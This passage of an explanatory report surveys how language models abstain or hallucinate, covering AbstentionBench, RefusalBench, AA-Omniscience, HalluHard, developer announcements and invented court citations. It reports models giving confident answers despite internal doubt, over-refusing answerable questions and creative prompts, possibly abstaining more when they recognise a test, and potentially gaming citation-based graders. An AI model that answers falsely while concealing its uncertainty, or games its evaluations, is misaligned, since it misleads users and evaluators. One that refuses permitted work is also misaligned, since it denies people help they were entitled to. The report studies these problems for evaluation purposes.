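| The same model after DeepSeek R1 reasoning training | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after s1.1 reasoning training | 80% | 43% |

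The drop averaged 24 percentage points and also appeared on mathematics and science questions, the subjects such training concentrates on. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally detect an unsolvable problem but don't report this in their answers.

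Two models are limited evidence for a claim about reasoning training in general. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons before it answers, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers lowered abstention from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. These drops are far smaller than the hallucination tax described earlier. Supervised fine-tuning did more harm on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

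A developer can't rely on AbstentionBench alone. No one could answer nearly all of its unanswerable questions, so it doesn't test whether a model abstains when it lacks a fact that another model might know, such as the birthplace of an obscure archer. Its grader is also a small language model, which agreed with people on 88% of a sample. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain and tests them on the benchmark, reports 82.3% agreement. A gap of a few points between two models' scores could therefore come from the grader's errors.

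The newest models in the original results date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's systems. The benchmark is still useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without much loss of precision, so the untuned model should be tested with such a prompt in any comparison.

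### RefusalBench and flawed documents

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested what models do when the documents they receive are flawed. They started with 100 questions that came with one passage each and 100 that came with several documents, all of which leading models could answer. Language models then rewrote the questions or documents to introduce one of six flaws:

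- ambiguity, such as "bat" meaning an animal or sports equipment
- contradiction, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million
- missing information
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income
- a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle

Each flaw came in three strengths. A competent model should still answer at the lowest strength, but refuse and name the flaw at the other two. All the models that wrote the altered questions had to approve each one. A human expert then checked 180 questions from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage questions and 88.3% of the others.

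Refusal accuracy counts a refusal as correct only if the model also gives the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one passage, at 73.0%, but only 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest there, at 47.4%. Models often chose "missing information" when the real flaw was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. A user who is told that information is missing will look for more documents, when the ones already supplied may need closer reading.

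GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models with fewer missed refusals generally had more unnecessary ones (the two rates had a correlation of −0.78), so much of the difference between models was in how cautious they were overall. GPT-4o would probably refuse fewer answerable questions with ordinary documents, because even the answerable questions in this test contained a slight flaw.

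DPO versions of OLMo 2, an open model, refused more accurately than supervised versions at every size, and 3.4 times as accurately at 7 billion parameters. However, the best DPO version reached only 19.3% refusal accuracy. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens (word pieces) of extra reasoning added less than one percentage point.

Claude 4 Sonnet also helped write the questions and graded the answers on the single-passage set, which could have biased the results in its favour. Any bias is probably smaller for refusals, since software checked those by matching the stated reason to the correct one. The flaws are artificial, and real documents may contradict each other less plainly.

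### Later training, other languages and pressure

Fine-tuning an abstaining model again, as a company might do on its own material, can make it abstain less. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multi-step questions from HotpotQA, and its abstention on false-premise questions fell sharply. A classifier trained on the original model's hidden states could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the fine-tuned model's hidden states, so the signal had apparently survived even though the model no longer acted on it. Abstention largely recovered after 60 training updates on abstention data.

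They then compared ways to restore abstention. The table gives results on a mix of answerable questions and questions about concepts that don't exist. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Repair | Abstention F1 | Refusal gap | Right on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 13.8 points | 30.7% |
| R-Tuning data | 68.3 | 8.9 points | 27.1% |
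| Rehearsal | 67.0 | 1.4 points | 29.2% |
| DPO | 69.5 | 14.4 points | 29.0% |
| HCNR | 71.9 | 35.8 points | 30.3% |

Every repair roughly doubled the F1 score. But when half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything has an F1 of 66.7, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. Rehearsal, which usually means mixing in earlier training data, seems to have produced a model that does almost exactly this. R-Tuning data also made the model worse at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

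HCNR, proposed by Shi, Wang and colleagues, resets the weights that matter most for abstention and least for the new task, then adjusts them to work with the rest of the model. It produced the widest refusal gap here and reduced accuracy only slightly. On false-premise questions, however, the gap was 17.6 points, compared with 23.3 without any repair. It is safest to repeat the whole test after any later fine-tuning.

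The language of a task can also affect how often a model abstains unnecessarily. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gave models document tasks in Japanese and English versions. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained unnecessarily on 14.8% of tasks in one language and 37.0% in the other. GPT-5-nano's rates, in the same order, were 7.4% and 1.9%, so a developer can't assume that every model will over-abstain more in the same language.

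Users may also push for an answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) describes a medical test in which abstaining was clearly correct. People with a hand in cold or warm water read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks," and language models had to rate their pain from the transcript alone. A simple classifier could detect pain somewhat better than chance from the sound of the voice, but not from the words.

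With ordinary prompts, six of the seven models abstained at least 99% of the time. Under prompts claiming that a physician needed a number immediately, a single model's abstention rate could range from 18% to 100% depending on the wording. One of those prompts forbade abstention, so a number given with low confidence might be a reasonable reply. De and Pavuluri therefore also counted *confident* ratings. Llama 3.1 8B gave them 76% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had looked as safe as the best models under ordinary prompts, gave them 53% of the time, and the other models at most 15%.

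Pressure doesn't always reduce abstention. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when the evidence was neutral, abstention in gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points if the user insisted on a claim. The user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so that request may have caused the increase. A confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 points in Gemma. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini abstained less reliably after a run of answerable questions. Release tests should therefore include whole conversations. None of these experiments compared a model before and after abstention training, so it is unclear whether such training makes a model more or less susceptible to pressure.

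### What to do about common failures

The causes and remedies below come mostly from experiments in earlier sections.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same "I don't know" on unrelated questions | Abstention examples from one narrow area | Add a similar answerable question for each, which stopped the spread in Jain and colleagues' study |
| Refusals of jokes and poems | Training refusals for prompts that need no facts, as in Recall Rewrite | Keep the original answer for those prompts |
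| Confidence that is accurate on one dataset only | Adjusting probabilities on that dataset, as with the selector that failed on NQ-Open | Readjust them on questions from the intended source |
| Shorter answers | A penalty for unsupported claims with no reward for completeness | Reward coverage, which kept answers fuller in Wang and colleagues' study |
| Citations on trivial claims | Points for every supported sentence and useful citation | Give no credit for citing claims that need no source |

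The remedies for repeated refusals and short answers have the best evidence, because researchers added one element and measured the change. But adding answerable questions that resemble unanswerable ones doesn't make the remaining abstentions more informative. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to follow a refusal with a clarification and grades the two separately, which would also show whether the model is repeating a stock phrase.

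Nobody has tested whether keeping the original answers would end refusals of creative tasks. Readjusting probabilities is a standard correction, but it can't help if the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on the new questions. A different signal may transfer better, since the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built on a model's internal components improved decisions on benchmarks it wasn't trained on.

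The advice on trivial citations follows from how the rewards work, and no experiment has tested its effect separately. Following it could also encourage models to make vague remarks, as DR Tulu's reward might, so developers should count specific claims as well as citations.

### A minimal release report

A release report should cover at least two confidence thresholds, because a model can be useful at one and harmful at another. The figures below are invented. They describe results on 1,000 general questions, 200 questions about drug doses, and a separate set of questions with documents.

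| | Untuned, τ = 0.5 | Tuned, τ = 0.5 | Untuned, τ = 0.9 | Tuned, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 65% | 88% | 30% |
| Wrong, share of answers | 37% | 23% | 36% | 6% |
| Over-abstention | 3% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| Utility per 100 questions | 12.0 | 17.5 | −23.0 | 1.2 |
| Citation recall | 62% | 85% | 62% | 88% |
| Citation precision | 70% | 83% | 71% | 85% |
| Drug doses: coverage | 92% | 55% | 90% | 20% |
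| Drug doses: wrong, share of answers | 50% | 30% | 49% | 12.5% |
| Drug doses: over-abstention | 4% | 22% | 4% | 44% |
| Drug doses: utility per 100 questions | 0 | 11.0 | −35.5 | −0.5 |

The tuned model does better than the untuned one at both thresholds. But at τ = 0.9, the more appropriate threshold for drug doses, it does slightly worse on dose questions than a model that never answers. The general results would not have shown this. The developer could raise the cut-off for dose questions or send them to a pharmacist.

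A declined question should count towards over-abstention only if the model gets it right at least as often as the threshold τ requires. At τ = 0.9, that means at least 90% of the time, so declining a question that the model gets right 70% of the time is sensible. An evaluation should also report the number of questions, the grader's error rate and the variation between runs. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, runs every question three times and reports the spread.

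## How much deployed models have improved

Most of the training experiments described so far used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots publish test scores but little about how they trained their models, so it is much easier to show that commercial models have improved than to show why.

### Answers from memory

AA-Omniscience tests models without search. Its Omniscience Index, described earlier, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Jackson and colleagues announced the first results in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8. Later that month Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33 on the same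 version of the test.

The next table shows how often five models were right, were wrong or abstained on that version. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't right) or the net score. "Abstained" includes a few partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
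|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

OpenAI's and Google's models improved in different ways. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it had more knowledge, and it abstained even less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had hardly any more knowledge than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave 19 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and no fewer right ones. The supervised methods described earlier all had a worse trade-off between wrong answers avoided and right answers lost.

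Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions. Haiku limited its wrong answers by abstaining on most of the test, while Gemini answered more than three times as many questions correctly as Haiku. Their hallucination rates are far apart because the rate is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly.

In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. A model that small can't know the answers to many expert questions, so it presumably abstained on nearly all of them.

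The leaderboard has also contained at least one apparent mistake. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, although its rate at launch was 48%.

### A harder version of the test

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It now lists 3,000 questions, half the original number. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions can't be compared. Scores on the first version may also have shifted in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its general index and scores on the affected tests rose slightly.

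On 1 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The company's summary doesn't give Carbon's accuracy, but its net score and its hallucination rate of 11% are enough to work it out. If *c* is the percentage right and *i* the percentage wrong,

c − i = 54

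i = 0.11 × (100 − c)

which gives c ≈ 59 and i ≈ 5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | at least 2% | – | 4% | 46 or less |

Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better model when the threshold τ is above about 0.35. About 93% of the answers it gives are right, so at any threshold up to about 0.93 it does better than a model that always abstains. That limit is 0.76 for Fable 5.1, and it was about 0.54 on the old questions for Claude 4.1 Opus, the first leader. Since the new questions are harder, the improvement at the top of the leaderboard is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

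Argon fits the description of the model least likely to hallucinate better than Carbon, which Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described that way. Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, and its net score must have been at most 46 because it wasn't among the three models with the highest net scores. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It made very few errors mainly by abstaining often.

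Carbon was also not yet widely deployed. According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, Google first offered it only to selected cybersecurity companies, while Argon was already available in the Gemini app.

There is little sign that developers raised their scores by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis makes public. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.991.

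Artificial Analysis also uses this test in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, so developers now have a reason to train for abstention. Accuracy has a weight of 10% in the index, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. With its current results, Fable 5.1 earns

10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 0.69) ≈ 8.4

out of a possible 15. If it replaced one wrong answer in every hundred with "I don't know", it would gain about 0.16. If it replaced the wrong answer with the *right* one, it would gain about 0.15. The right answer raises accuracy, but it also leaves fewer questions in the denominator of the hallucination rate, which makes the remaining errors count for more. The ranking no longer rewards guessing as plain accuracy does, though for a model like Fable 5.1 it gives no extra credit for knowing the answer.

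### Long answers with citations

AA-Omniscience uses short questions, but most people ask follow-up questions and want longer answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to that use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads each reply and writes a follow-up question, for three turns in all. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

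For the first three subjects, software checks up to five claims from each reply by looking up the cited source and, where possible, reading its full text. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as described (a *reference* failure) or doesn't support the claim (a *content* failure). For programming, the grader checks whole replies for software packages or functions that don't exist. The table gives hallucination rates for the two strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without web search.

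| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search usually helped, but it made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions or to Opus 4.5 on programming. It was better at preventing reference failures, where the cited source doesn't exist, than content failures, where the source doesn't support the claim. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

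GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus 4.5, which relied more on encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues think some of the remaining errors occur because many papers are available only as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. If so, better software would fix those errors without further training.

Later in the conversation, the models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the false references from their first reply. On the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn.

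The high rates partly reflect the choice of questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had hallucination rates of around 1% without search on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without reasoning averaged 71.8%. In OpenAI's tests without browsing, hallucination rates on FActScore's biographies ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models. With browsing, OpenAI reported 1.0% to 5.7% for five of them. A single hallucination rate for GPT-5 therefore means little without knowing which test was used and whether the model could browse.

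HalluHard's software extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a model trained against it could lower its measured hallucination rate by leaving citations off doubtful claims. The benchmark also gives no credit for a useful answer or a sensible abstention. The grader agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of reference judgments and 87.9% of content judgments, but that check covered only ten replies, all on research questions.

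In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and papers with real but obscure ones. Models often abstained on the invented items and guessed about the obscure ones. They attribute this to obscure papers leaving some trace in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile. This fits the results of HypoTermInstruct, in which training on invented terms did little to improve biographies of real people. A developer who tests only with invented names could therefore greatly overestimate how well a model abstains.

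### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) claimed that ChatGPT's new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also claimed 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations where users had reported factual errors.

The announcement gives these reductions but not the error rates. A fall from 20% to 9.5% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.095% are both reductions of 52.5%, but the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital. The announcement also doesn't report how often the new model abstained or how many correct claims it made.

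OpenAI also describes the new model's answers as shorter, and shorter answers contain fewer claims that can be wrong. In an invented example, the old model makes 100 claims on a set of prompts, 10 of them false, and the new one makes 60, 4.75 of them false. The number of false claims falls by 52.5%, but the share of claims that are false falls only from 10% to about 8%.

The second figure comes from conversations with reported errors, where some earlier model did badly. If that model was GPT-5.3 Instant or a closely related model, a new model with the same overall error rate could look better on these conversations just by making its mistakes in other conversations.

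It can be hard to separate an error from a correction, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. A user asks whether some algebra looks right. GPT-5.5 Instant first says that it does, then finds the mistake and solves the equation correctly. OpenAI rightly presents this as the better of two answers, but a user who read only the first line would think the algebra was right.

Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on both documents, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that hallucinations are down. But he objects that some scores come with too little explanation to interpret, and that Google switches between comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and with Gemini 3.1 Pro in a way that always makes Argon the winner. By his summary, the model card mentions the usual kinds of training data and methods, which isn't enough to tell whether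 Google used abstention examples, preference pairs or a penalty for wrong answers.

Mowshowitz also points out that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise a test, and that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. If a model is more cautious when it recognises a test, it could abstain more often in tests than in ordinary use.

### Crediting the gain to fine-tuning

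Between one commercial model and the next, a developer may change the pretraining data, the size of the model, its fine-tuning, how long it reasons and how it searches. HalluHard allows a rough separation of some of these changes, because Fan and colleagues tested OpenAI's models in several configurations:

| Configuration | Average hallucination rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 71.8% | – |
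| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8% | −13.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | −5.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | −15.6 points |

Search lowered the rate more than changing models did. The 13-point improvement between models reflects everything OpenAI changed in training, so it is unknown how much came from fine-tuning for abstention or citation. Some of the improvement from search may also come from fine-tuning, because developers can train a model to search well and cite what it finds, as the DR Tulu researchers did.

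More reasoning does not reliably reduce hallucination. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073.

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best public evidence that a developer has improved abstention itself. Accuracy barely changed, so greater knowledge doesn't explain the improvement. Both models received the same instructions and had no search. A change in size is also an unlikely explanation, since Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to have more knowledge but don't always hallucinate less. Fine-tuning is the most plausible cause, but Google could also have changed how the model reasons before it answers. In Fan and colleagues'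 short-question experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it.

A developer could measure the effect of abstention training by testing one model before and after it, with the same prompt and no search, and publishing the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for both versions. Academic experiments do this with small models, but outsiders can only compare large commercial models as finished products. A training method that cuts errors in an 8-billion-parameter model may add little to a commercial model that its developer has already trained for honesty in other ways.

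### Invented cases in court

Even rare errors can do serious harm, as false citations in court filings have shown. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The other side and the court spent time looking for these decisions, which were falsely attributed to real judges.

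It is tempting to use the number of such cases as a measure of how often models hallucinate. But the number of recorded cases depends on several things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × chance that a filing contains a false citation × chance that nobody removes it × chance that someone notices and the court records it

Only the second factor depends directly on the model. Suppose four times as many filings are written with AI, the chance of a false citation halves, lawyers check as carefully as before, and courts become one and a half times as likely to notice. Recorded cases then triple (4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3), although the model makes half as many errors per filing. Publicity alone could produce such a rise, because it leads opposing lawyers to look up every citation. Better models could also make lawyers less careful, which would raise the third factor.

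A clerk can discover an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Fan and colleagues found content failures far more common than reference failures in every model they tested, and even with search, about a third of claims on legal questions had one or the other. If search and fine-tuning mainly remove invented names, the number of recorded cases of hallucination could fall while lawyers keep citing real decisions for things those decisions never held.
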